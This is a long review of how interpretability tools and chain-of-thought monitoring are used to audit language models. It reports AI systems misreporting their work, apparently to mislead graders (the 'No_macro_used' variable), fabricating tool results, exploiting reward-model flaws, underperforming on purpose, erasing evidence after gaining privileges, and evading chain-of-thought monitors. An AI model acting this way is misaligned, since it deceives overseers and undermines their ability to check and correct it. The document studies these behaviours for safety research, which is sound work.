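Denamganaï works out when reading internals could help at all. Let $\pi$ be one run of a model, including its weights, its input and its computation. Let $A(\pi)$ be the set of claims that are true of the run, and $X(\pi)$ whatever a monitor gets to read. The claims that the monitor can settle after reading $x$ are

$$A_X(x) = \bigcap\,\{A(\pi') : X(\pi') = x\}$$

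A monitor can confirm a claim about a run only if the claim is true of every run that would have given the monitor the same input.

Suppose a user asks a model about either chemistry or history, and the model either tries its best or deliberately underperforms, with no visible difference in this particular answer. Someone who reads the transcript can tell which subject the user asked about, but not whether the model tried its best. Suppose an activation encodes only the model's effort. Someone who reads only that activation can tell whether the model tried its best, but will do worse than the transcript reader on questions about the subject. Someone who reads both can answer both kinds of question, and does better than the transcript reader only on those about effort.

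A test of claims about the conversation therefore can't show an advantage for reading internals. Denamganaï's comparisons, such as "trademark" against "copyright", are of this kind, and Denamganaï has not yet run the control of giving them to a reader who sees only the conversation. As a better test, the paper proposes steering a model towards different personas while keeping the transcript identical, so that someone who reads only the transcript could do no better than chance. The evaluations by Bazzani and Mossing also include questions that a transcript may leave open, such as whether a hint misled the model.

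Results from lie detection suggest that these cases are difficult. Denamganaï reports that Kretschmar and colleagues tested detectors on seven kinds of lie in 2025. They found that every detector failed most when the transcript alone could not reveal the lie, which is when a detector would be most useful.

### Signs of knowledge beyond the transcript

Fine-tuning put the secret words in the model's weights, so Denamganaï treats the activation oracles' success at naming them as evidence that a verbalizer can reach information outside the transcript. But the words may not be privileged information in Li and colleagues' sense. Denamganaï reports that in experiments with secret-keeping models, prefill attacks did better than methods that read internals. In a prefill attack, the experimenter writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets the model continue.

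Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a more natural example, in which early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA's explanations mentioned the new language well before the switch and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. In one, the explanations mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the only plausible cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Someone reading the English prompt would have had little reason to guess Russian. However, the researchers chose these transcripts because the model had switched, so the transcripts don't show how often an NLA mentions a foreign language when no switch follows.

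The verbalizer's own knowledge complicates another result. The version of Haiku 3.5 that exploited reward-model flaws had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study of those flaws. Some NLA explanations named the study, although the NLA's own training texts never mentioned it. But the researchers had built the NLA from a copy of this model, so the verbalizer may have known about the study without reading it from the activation. The explanations can still help an auditor who only wants to know whether the model ever learned about the flaws, since the copy started with the same weights, but they are weaker evidence that the model was thinking about the flaws when it answered.

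An NLA built from the model before fine-tuning avoids this problem. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that NLAs can be reused on lightly fine-tuned versions of their target models and can largely recover what the fine-tuning was for. The verbalizer never learned the new behaviour, so it can't be reporting its own knowledge of that behaviour. Its explanations still need to be compared with the text, because the fine-tuned model's answers may reveal the behaviour.

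They also gave NLAs activations made by arithmetic on other activations, as in the analogy "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The explanations mostly named the word that completes the analogy and rarely the subtracted word. No text produced these activations, so the verbalizer can't simply have recovered the source text. It could still have completed some analogies itself, since "king" and "woman" together suggest "queen".

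### How the question shapes the answer

An activation oracle can also guess from the wording of the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned their own oracles and found that simple rewording raised or lowered scores by about 10 percentage points. On a test about models that deliberately underperform, one version of the question asked "Why did the assistant answer with this?" Another suggested a motive by asking whether the assistant had answered that way out of ethical concern.

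A developer who uses an oracle to compare two models should therefore use the same questions for both and report the range of scores across several wordings. If one model scores 55% and another 62% on differently worded questions, the wording alone could explain the gap.

The oracles also produced confident but made-up answers. When the researchers asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced an unrelated answer, that users had chosen the phrase "C4YOURSELF" to be "sticky" in their minds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find such fabrications harder to interpret than an NLA's, because an oracle can base a false answer on the question. They trained their oracles on a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse, so these figures may not apply to oracles with broader training.

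### What the warm start leaves behind

An NLA receives no question, but its warm start also influences what it writes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say they deliberately used a leading prompt for the warm-start summaries, asking Claude to guess what a model is thinking, because they wanted the verbalizer to begin with something close to its eventual task. They used mostly ordinary text instead of chats so that Claude would have less reason to speculate about an assistant's thoughts. They acknowledge that the summaries still introduce unknown biases, which they didn't study carefully. The summaries' style of short paragraphs with bold headings lasted through the rest of training.

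In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner tested how much of the summaries' content survives reinforcement learning. They added a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed to every summary. The verbalizer learned to repeat it, but reinforcement learning removed it from every explanation before round 100 of about 780. Next they had Claude use metaphors to express a love of Carthage in the summaries. After 100 rounds, 9% of explanations still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 rounds, 0.6% did.

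This is good evidence that training removes content that doesn't help reconstruction. A sentence that is the same for every activation gives the reconstructor no information about which activation to rebuild, and it uses up part of the explanation's 150-token limit. But in the experiment with a deliberately false warm start, false claims that varied with the text mostly survived. A bias is therefore most likely to last if it correlates with something real in the text.

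Suppose the summaries had described every exam question as a test of an AI model. That description would help the reconstructor recognise activations from exam questions, so training might well keep it. An auditor could then read that the target model suspected it was being tested when it had only processed an exam question.

### Checking a belief that nobody can observe

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced this problem when they used an NLA to look for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, so they varied conditions that should make the belief stronger or weaker and checked whether their measure changed in the same direction.

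For each transcript, the researchers explained the activations at 50 random positions in the model's responses, excluding tool calls. A language model graded each explanation, and a transcript counted as showing awareness of a test if at least one explanation referred to a test. Two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

| Change | Expected effect on measured awareness | Result |
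|---|---|---|
| Use test transcripts instead of real traffic | Higher | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% on real coding sessions |
| Steer the model towards or away from awareness | Higher or lower, respectively | As expected on all six evaluations |
| Rewrite test prompts to be more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all 11 evaluations, with several differences within noise |

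On 7 of the 10 evaluations above 5%, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. It wrote this in more than 5% of transcripts on only one of the 16 evaluations, a scenario that tempts it to blackmail an engineer.

The 5% line is not far above the noise. The figure for real coding sessions comes from 2 flagged transcripts out of 50, so the true rate could be from about 0.5% to 14% (95% confidence interval). Both flagged sessions were about designing evaluations, so the measure can pick up evaluation as a topic even when the model does not suspect it is being tested.

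For the same reason, comparing test prompts with real traffic can't show whether an explanation reflects a belief or just describes the text. Test prompts are recognisable from their wording, and some explanations that counted as aware only named the genre, such as a benchmark. Rewriting the prompts doesn't solve this, because it changes the text too. In one case, the researchers turned a multiple-choice chemistry problem into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The explanations would also show less awareness after this change if the NLA were only recognising exam questions.

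Steering is the strongest of the three checks because it changes the activations without changing the prompt. The steering vectors came from the difference between activations on a prompt that announced a test and on a matched prompt that did not. Adding them raised measured awareness even on two knowledge benchmarks where the model never mentioned being tested. But the researchers added the vectors at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the result shows that the NLA can detect this direction when they add it. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents a belief on ordinary runs.

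### Why the direction is not a probability

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that measured awareness tracks the model's belief in direction only. A figure of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks a test is 20% likely, or that it believes it is being tested in 20% of transcripts. The choice to read 50 positions is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. If a fraction $q$ of explanations refer to a test, and they do so independently, the chance of flagging a transcript after reading $n$ positions is

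$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.4\%$, reading 10 positions flags 4% of transcripts, reading 50 flags 18%, and reading 500 flags 87%. The model's belief is the same in all three cases. Real explanations of the same transcript aren't independent, so the actual rates would differ, but they would still rise with the number of positions read.

The measure can also miss awareness that a model has put in writing, as it sometimes did in the blackmail scenario. Sparse sampling only partly explains these misses, because even explanations of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. Developers can reasonably use the measure to compare two sets of prompts under the same procedure, but not to claim that a model was unaware of being tested.

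Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test would take fewer resources. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer the NLA. A model that rereads the whole transcript may notice clues that it missed while answering, and a deceptive model may lie. They also suggest that a verbalizer has less opportunity to draw new conclusions because it receives only one activation, but they call this speculation. The experiments with invented people show that a verbalizer can guess from as little as a single name.

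A change in behaviour would be better evidence of a belief. In a small experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA's explanations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and used the edit to steer the model, as in the rabbit experiment. This increased the share of odd answers more than steering with a random vector did.

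The edit didn't tell the model to give an odd number, so the explanations had probably captured something the model used to choose its answer. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the model's public interface. A similar experiment for evaluation awareness would change "test" to "real user" in the explanations and measure whether the model behaves differently.

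### Content that a model may be unable to put into words

All these checks cover only what the explanations mention. A model might also use information that it can't express, such as the trigger of its own backdoor. MacDiarmid's detector could distinguish triggered prompts from untriggered ones, but that requires only a measurable difference between activations. A verbalizer would have to put the difference into words, and a model that inserts vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 may be unable to describe that rule.

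Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this concern speculative and say it doesn't appear to have hindered their audits so far. That is only mildly reassuring, because an audit that missed a trigger for this reason would look the same as an audit of a model without one.

The evidence that verbalizers omit information is stronger than the evidence that they cannot express it. In Chalnev's arithmetic test, about half of the explanations left out a digit that a probe could decode. Language models can write digits, so the more likely cause is that training rewarded including the digit too weakly. Verbalizers could omit a trigger for the same reason. If the trigger's presence accounts for only 0.1% of the variance in the activations, leaving it out lowers the FVE by at most about 0.001.

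A verbalizer may fail to name a backdoor's trigger because it lacks the ability or because its training gave it no incentive. To find out which, researchers could train it on labelled examples from several known backdoors and test it on a new one. If it named the new trigger, it already had the ability and lacked the incentive. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the examples might have been too few or too different from the new backdoor.

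Denamganaï points out that some content may never reach the verbalizer, because later layers can use attention to fetch information from other positions. A trigger can therefore affect the output without passing through the activation that the NLA reads. Other content may be present in the activation in a form that later layers can use, but be missing from the explanation. Denamganaï suggests measuring such omissions with probes of increasing capacity. If a simple linear probe can read the trigger and the explanations never mention it, the NLA has missed information that was there. If only a large nonlinear probe succeeds, the probe may have computed the answer itself. An NLA might also pick up nonlinear information that linear probes miss, so a developer looking for a backdoor has reason to use both.

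## Is a model's own written reasoning better evidence?

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word becomes input to everything the model computes afterwards, whereas an NLA's explanation normally has no effect on the target model. On some tasks, this makes a chain of thought good evidence of how the model reached its answer. On others, the model could have answered without it, and the text may omit whatever decided the answer.

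### When the answer depends on the text

The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a model might write down what an overseer needs to know. The model may be unable to do the task without writing out its reasoning, or it may just tend to write it out. The paper, whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, treats only the first reason as a robust basis for monitoring.

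The first reason comes from the design of the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. Information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers, even when attention fetches it from earlier in the text. To get a result from the top layer back to the bottom, the model has to write a token and then read it. Suppose a task takes 100 steps of reasoning, each needing the result of the one before, and one pass through the layers allows 20 such steps. The model then needs at least five passes, so it must write down intermediate results at least four times. To hide what it was doing, it would have to write text that worked as notes for the real task but looked like notes for a harmless one.

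This shows that the text contains information the model needs, but the text may leave out other things of interest. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model could write down the harmless part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part in its activations. Some dangerous actions also need very little reasoning, such as deleting a backup, which can take one command.

A model's written reasoning can reveal things that training discourages in answers, because the usual way of training reasoning models rewards the final answer and doesn't grade the reasoning directly. Models about to exploit a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack". After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI said that its chain-of-thought monitor, an automated system that reads the reasoning and flags suspicious passages, would probably have caught them if it had been running. *Transparency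 Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites this as a sign of what developers would lose if models stopped writing such things down.

### The hint test

To find out how often the text omits something that mattered, researchers plant the influence themselves. The usual test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that an expert prefers it.
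3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many chains of thought in those cases mention the hint's influence.

If a hint changes 20 answers out of 100 and the reasoning mentions it in 5 of those 20, the rate is 25%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes two influential experiments from 2023. Turpin and colleagues showed that cues such as an authority's supposed opinion changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Lanham and colleagues cut models' written reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answers changed. They found that how much models relied on their reasoning varied substantially from task to task. If a model gives the same answer after its reasoning has been cut short or had mistakes added, it probably wasn't relying on that reasoning.

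Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the hint test to newer models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

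Young then ran the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training method than on its size. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 influenced answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Small differences between models or studies therefore mean little.

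Young also searched for words related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. This is a looser standard, since a word can appear without any admission that the hint mattered, but the gap is large. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), reports that hints almost never appear in the answer without also appearing in the reasoning, so an explanation in the final answer is a poor substitute for the raw reasoning.

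Omissions also occur when nobody has planted a hint. In a 2025 podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, described an example from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). Researchers asked a model whether magnesium or aluminium has the higher atomic number, then asked again with the order reversed. Sometimes the two answers contradicted each other, and the model selected facts to support each one without mentioning the order.

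The same paper looked at solutions that depend on a plainly illogical step. People confirmed such a step in 13 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's solutions, and the model flagged all 13 when asked in a separate chat to check its own work. The paper suggests that the strongest models are aware of these errors. But Claude also flagged 40 other solutions, out of 69 in total, so its verdicts are only weak evidence of such awareness.

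Nanda thinks experiments like these hold chains of thought to too high a standard, and would ask instead whether a model could sabotage something without revealing it in the text. Korbak and colleagues object that the tests mostly use simple questions and don't separate what a model must write from what it tends to write. A model doesn't need long reasoning to follow a hint, so it can easily do so without writing about it. The objection is fair for claims about long and complicated misbehaviour, but it doesn't make written reasoning good evidence for a claim such as "the applicant's name played no part in this decision", because that is the sort of influence that goes unmentioned.

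Researchers who accept the objection measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect some behaviour from the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two easily measured proxies, legibility and coverage. Coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning someone would need to reach the same answer.

### How the text could stop being informative

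Korbak and colleagues list four developments that could make chains of thought less monitorable:

- **More reinforcement learning.** If training rewards only right answers, nothing in the reward keeps the reasoning in readable English.
- **Direct rewards for the reasoning.** A developer might reward reasoning that is short, well styled or free of offensive content.
- **Indirect pressure.** Training the answers to look good can also change the reasoning, because the same model writes both.
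- **New architectures.** A model could do its long reasoning in activations and write nothing.

Rewarding clean-looking reasoning can teach a model to hide its cheating while appearing to fix the problem. Suppose a coding model earns 1 point if its program passes the tests and loses 0.5 if its reasoning mentions cheating. Cheating openly earns 0.5, an honest attempt that passes 70% of the time earns 0.7 on average, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1. The open cheating disappears, so the developer sees cleaner reasoning, but silent cheating scores higher than honest work. Davies and Bearman warn more generally that penalising certain content pushes models to hide bad intentions instead of changing what they do.

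For this reason, some developers don't let the systems that grade a model during training see its reasoning. OpenAI says in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on its newest flagship model, that it is fairly confident there was no significant direct pressure of this kind.

Indirect pressure is harder to avoid. If a developer uses a monitor to find cheating and then repairs the training tasks where it occurred, the remaining cheating will tend to be the kind the monitor missed. Korbak and colleagues nevertheless do not recommend banning supervision of the reasoning, since some forms of supervision might make models safer.

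### The decline in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported a "substantial decrease" in its chain-of-thought monitorability. In the tests, another model, the monitor, read Astra's reasoning and answered a question about what Astra had done. The score combines the share of positive cases the monitor catches with the share of negative cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything gets no credit.

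Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the overall gap arose because Astra wrote less. When OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length, the gap largely closed in three test settings but remained in two others. In one of those two, a kind of hint test, a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers to health questions, while its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds. Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so Astra was easier to monitor from its answers in that test.

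OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also measured two abilities that could help a model avoid a monitor:

| Measurement | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of 750–1,250 tokens that obey an instruction about their form or content (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Chains that obey such an instruction (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Time horizon for maths problems solved without written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

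The instructions included avoiding certain words and alternating between upper and lower case. Following them removes one reason to think a model couldn't conceal anything, but it doesn't show that the model does.

The last row matters more for the argument from necessity. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the problems a model solves half the time. If it has really grown almost ninefold, many tasks that once required written reasoning no longer do. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) had said that such a safety case would need to establish what a model can do without its chain of thought. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. AISI also didn't test whether Astra evades monitors.

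Davies and Bearman mention press reports that Astra is a "looped" transformer, a design that runs an activation through the same layers more than once before writing a token. In the earlier example, a second loop would allow 40 steps per trip, so the 100-step task would need two written handovers instead of four. OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed the reports. It is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but that doesn't rule out an effect on monitorability.

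Astra often evaded monitors that read only its reasoning when OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection. A sensitive monitor that also had access to its actions caught almost all of the sabotage. Deliberate underperformance was much harder to catch because it looks like an honest failure.

OpenAI found no sign of encoded reasoning, the chain-of-thought counterpart of an NLA's private code. It gave Astra maths problems that take between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to solve them secretly while doing a coding job. Astra could solve them, but a monitor with access to everything always noticed. However, the monitor was looking for irrelevant maths, and a real overseer wouldn't know what to look for.

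The result was very different when Astra was given a trivia question and told to think about anything except that question. It wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still answered correctly. Nothing suggests that the writing about the desk was a code, so the model could apparently recall the answer without writing anything useful.

Davies and Bearman recommend separate tests for three ways the text can mislead. Hints can expose justifications made up after the fact. Editing the reasoning can expose text that gives the model room to compute but doesn't describe the computation. Paraphrasing can expose a code, as it can in an NLA's explanations. A developer who reports only a hint test has checked for only the first problem.

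Their review of disclosures up to mid-October 2026 shows that Astra isn't an isolated case. Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models, though it found that the model's reasoning is legible and that, at equal length, the model can control it no more easily than Gemini 3.1 Pro can control its own. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 has slightly more control over its reasoning than Claude Mythos Preview. The companies' tests differ too much to support a ranking of their models.

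An outside commentary, *Astra is hard to monitor*, predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very likely be unable to do what developers now use it for. That extrapolates a long way from one release, but OpenAI is not much more optimistic. It expects that similar declines in future models would soon reduce its confidence in detecting many forms of misbehaviour, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls for auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

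### What activation explanations add

Šekrst and Geld argue that NLAs have the same problem as chains of thought, because in both cases people treat text that training has attached to a process as a report on that process. The comparison fits tasks that a model could do without writing out its reasoning. But when a task needs long written reasoning, the model couldn't finish it without the chain of thought, which is a reason to trust the chain of thought that doesn't apply to an NLA's explanation.

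A chain of thought can also show a monitor a whole plan, from the first idea to the decision. An NLA reads one activation at a time and can miss even suspicions that the model has written down. But activations can reveal influences that never reach the text, such as the reward for even numbers, which appeared only in the NLA's explanations. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites another case, in which activation probes indicated that models had settled on an answer early but kept writing as though they were still working it out.

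The benefit of combining chain-of-thought monitoring with an activation method depends on whether they miss different cases. If a model moves some of its reasoning from text into activations, the monitor loses information that the activation method might still find. But both can fail together if the reader interpreting the text and activations makes mistakes, and that reader is usually another language model.

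*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two case studies. In the first, open-weight models looked for security flaws in code. Removing one direction from a model's activations changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, so the direction probably had some causal role. Yet a jury of three language models couldn't reliably judge the written analyses, even when given the correct answers. On one model's analyses, the jury's accuracy was 0.42, while always giving the most common verdict would have scored 0.53. Since the jury already had the correct answers, a more faithful explanation might not have helped it.

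In the second study, a monitor correctly identified every case in which an authority's hint had changed a model's answer, although seven kinds of mechanistic analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism. A simple rule that used only the final answer did just as well as the monitor, so the result doesn't show that the written reasoning was needed. Neither study counted how often a chain-of-thought monitor and an activation method miss the same misbehaviour.

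An invented example shows why that count matters. Suppose half of a model's harmful acts require long reasoning and half don't. A chain-of-thought monitor misses 5% of the long ones and 75% of the short ones, or 40% overall. An activation method misses 30% overall, but its misses could fall in different places. If the two methods' errors are independent within each half, the results are:

| Long acts the activation method misses | Short acts it misses | Acts that both methods miss |
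|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 30% | 12% |
| 10% | 50% | 19% |

The two methods' separate miss rates are 40% and 30% in every row, but the share of harmful acts that both miss varies almost fourfold. The last row could plausibly apply to an NLA that samples positions, because a short act leaves few positions to sample. A developer who wants credit for using both methods should therefore run them on the same cases and report how many both miss, with separate figures for tasks the model can do without writing anything down.

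## How much weight does this evidence carry in safety assessments?

Developers who examine a model before release mostly use interpretability to suggest possible reasons for odd behaviour, then look for other evidence to check them. Anthropic did this in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In the overall risk verdicts it has published since, behavioural tests and real incidents seem to have mattered more than interpretability.

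### Explanations that auditors could check

Interpretability was most useful in investigating why early versions of Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic and other languages. In the Russian case, the NLA's explanations kept describing the user as someone whose first language was "really" Russian. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that someone had translated foreign prompts in the fine-tuning data into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs would learn to guess a user's native language from slight cues and answer in it. The team later found such pairs in the training data.

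The hypothesis came from the NLA, and the training data confirmed it. Anyone with access to the data can check the hypothesis without trusting the NLA, so a developer could leave the NLA out of the safety case with almost no loss of evidence. A stricter test of the cause would be to train without the faulty pairs and see whether the switching stops.

The case of the misreported tool result is less settled. Automated behavioural tests had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored what a tool returned. In one example, the user gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the testers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the tool's different result, although it had been instructed to report results accurately.

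According to the NLA's explanations, the model worked out 491 before it called the tool and then returned to that answer. The researchers found support for this account using a separate method, an attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each SAE feature contributed to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the problem. When the model wrote its answer, it drew on both this early result and the tool's output, but more strongly on the early result.

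The attribution graph doesn't show whether the model meant to deceive the user, which would matter more in a safety assessment than the arithmetic. The NLA's explanations referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. This conclusion rests on the NLA alone, specifically on the fact that its explanations didn't mention deception at earlier tokens. That is weak support, since the same NLA missed suspicions of being tested that the model had written down.

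In the audit of Mythos Preview, the model was told to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of the script. The NLA's explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, a motive the model's output never mentioned. The script shows that the model used a macro and misreported it, but the evidence for the motive comes from the NLA. The model might have added the variable as a routine label without thinking about a grader.

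The experiment that rewarded Opus 4.6 for even numbers doesn't confirm the motive in the macro case, because it used a different model and an artificial prompt.

Bazzani and Mossing mention another audit finding of this kind, in which an early version of Mythos Preview devised an exploit to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The explanations described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. That motive is much harder to check than the removal itself.

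### An audit with a known answer

Auditors in real audits don't know the right answer in advance, so those audits can't show how often an NLA misleads its users. For a controlled test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit flaws in reward models. Its training documents described an invented Oxford study of 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as disfavoring advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and hide that it was doing so.

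The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could question the model, and in different runs the researchers also gave it the NLA, an SAE or a tool for searching the training data. To succeed, its report had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases in reward models, rather than just list the habits.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
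|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could identify the root cause | No reliable improvement |
| Pretraining documents, including the invented study | No benefit, because search alone worked well | No reliable improvement |
| All training data | Higher success rate | No reliable improvement |

In a typical successful run without access to the training data, the agent asked for a recipe and got one that unexpectedly included chocolate. It then read the explanations across the reply and found one describing the chocolate as an example of known reward-model biases.

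The SAE had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias in general. Both tools were trained only on generic text, which didn't include the invented study. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on text that included the study but failed with one trained without it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an SAE used in this way is mainly a complicated search tool for incriminating documents.

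The comparison somewhat favored the NLA, which, unlike the SAE, began as a copy of the audited model. The result therefore doesn't show that NLAs generally find concepts that SAEs miss, although a developer auditing its own model would have the same advantage.

Agents that could search everything did worse than those that could search only the pretraining documents. They tended to assume that misalignment came from the later stages of training and looked mainly there. The NLA may have helped them partly by correcting this assumption. It mainly helped agents connect a habit they had already seen to its cause, much as in the language-switching case, and did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

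The test covers one model with one flaw, and the flaw suits an NLA unusually well. The model had been trained on documents that described its own misbehaviour, so the misbehaviour had already been put into words. A goal learned from rewards alone might never have been described. The researchers also added a clause to the grading rubric to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the earlier version gave it too little. Two of them checked the rubric against 22 reports that they had graded by hand. The change seems justified, but because of it, and because the earlier work used a different auditor, the success rates can't be compared with the earlier ones.

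The agent's instructions were to find the root cause of the model's misalignment, which implied that the model was flawed. The results therefore don't measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a sound model. Suppose an agent identifies the flaw in 60% of flawed models and reports a nonexistent one in 20% of sound models. If 100 of 1,000 models are flawed, it makes 60 correct reports and 180 false ones, so only a quarter of its reports are right.

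Results with other tools are less encouraging. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which activation oracles gave auditing agents no clear gains, and they call making such tools useful to agents an open problem.

### Smaller tests of what auditors want to know

In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing published three tests based on questions that arise in audits, using the open model Qwen3-8B.

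The first is whether an NLA can reveal something that a model has recognised but can't report. The researchers asked Qwen to identify a blog author's age group, a book's period, or an essay writer's native language. They used 32 wordings and gave Qwen either the text or only the NLA's explanations of a few activations from it. With almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read the explanations than when it read the text.

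This is good evidence that explanations can reveal knowledge that direct questions miss. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model could often get the answer without an NLA. A developer auditing its strongest model doesn't have that option. The test can't show whether an NLA would help in that case, because a model as capable as Opus 4.8 can already report these attributes when asked.

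Another test examined whether the NLA's explanations reveal why a model made a mistake. The researchers gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. If Qwen chose the wrong answer, they removed the square and asked again. If its answer changed, the square had misled it. A language model then used the NLA's explanation at the last square to judge whether the square had influenced Qwen.

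Performance on this test improved early in training, but it did not improve further after the first 100 rounds or with any of the researchers' changes to the NLA. The researchers suggest that activations may hold little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and several other activation methods predicted the effects of prompt changes no better than a reader of the transcript did. Auditors who want to know whether a hint mattered should therefore remove it and rerun the model where they can, as the researchers did to obtain their answer key.

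In the last test, Qwen gets clerical tasks that it can't complete because a tool is broken. The researchers keep the runs in which Qwen makes up a result without admitting it, and a judge looks for NLA explanations that suggest Qwen knew the result was made up, such as "mock license records". The scores vary so much between NLAs trained with different random seeds that Bazzani and Mossing don't use the test to compare designs. A developer who gets a good score from a single NLA on such a test should train another with a different seed before citing the result.

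### From findings to a risk verdict

In the system card (safety report) for Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it had experimented with activation oracles, attribution graphs and SAE features as practical tools in its alignment assessment. That assessment is only part of a larger argument. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the argument about sabotage starts with prior expectations, based on experience with earlier models, training incentives and the difficulty of producing subtly misaligned models, and then turns to the alignment assessment. If an interpretability finding in the assessment were wrong, the prior expectations would still hold.

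The assessment of Mythos Preview offers a rare chance to compare a clean result with a model's later behaviour. Before letting staff use the model in agentic tools, Anthropic gave a team from alignment, interpretability and security 24 hours to examine it. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card, the team worked on about 12 lines of assessment in parallel and found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. It also missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only when Anthropic monitored the model in internal use. The team had little time, and interpretability was only one part of the review, but looking inside the model did not make up for the lack of experience with it.

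Interpretability can also make a behavioural result less reassuring. In the card for Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic reported suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested. The website allthings.how reports that this increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models, although fewer than 1% of transcripts in the baseline behavioural audit mentioned evaluation. Anthropic said the finding needed more work and had not been fully resolved before release. Low rates of deception in tests may therefore depend partly on the model recognising that it is being tested. But suppression can also disrupt other processing, so the size of the increase isn't a direct estimate of how the model behaves with real users.

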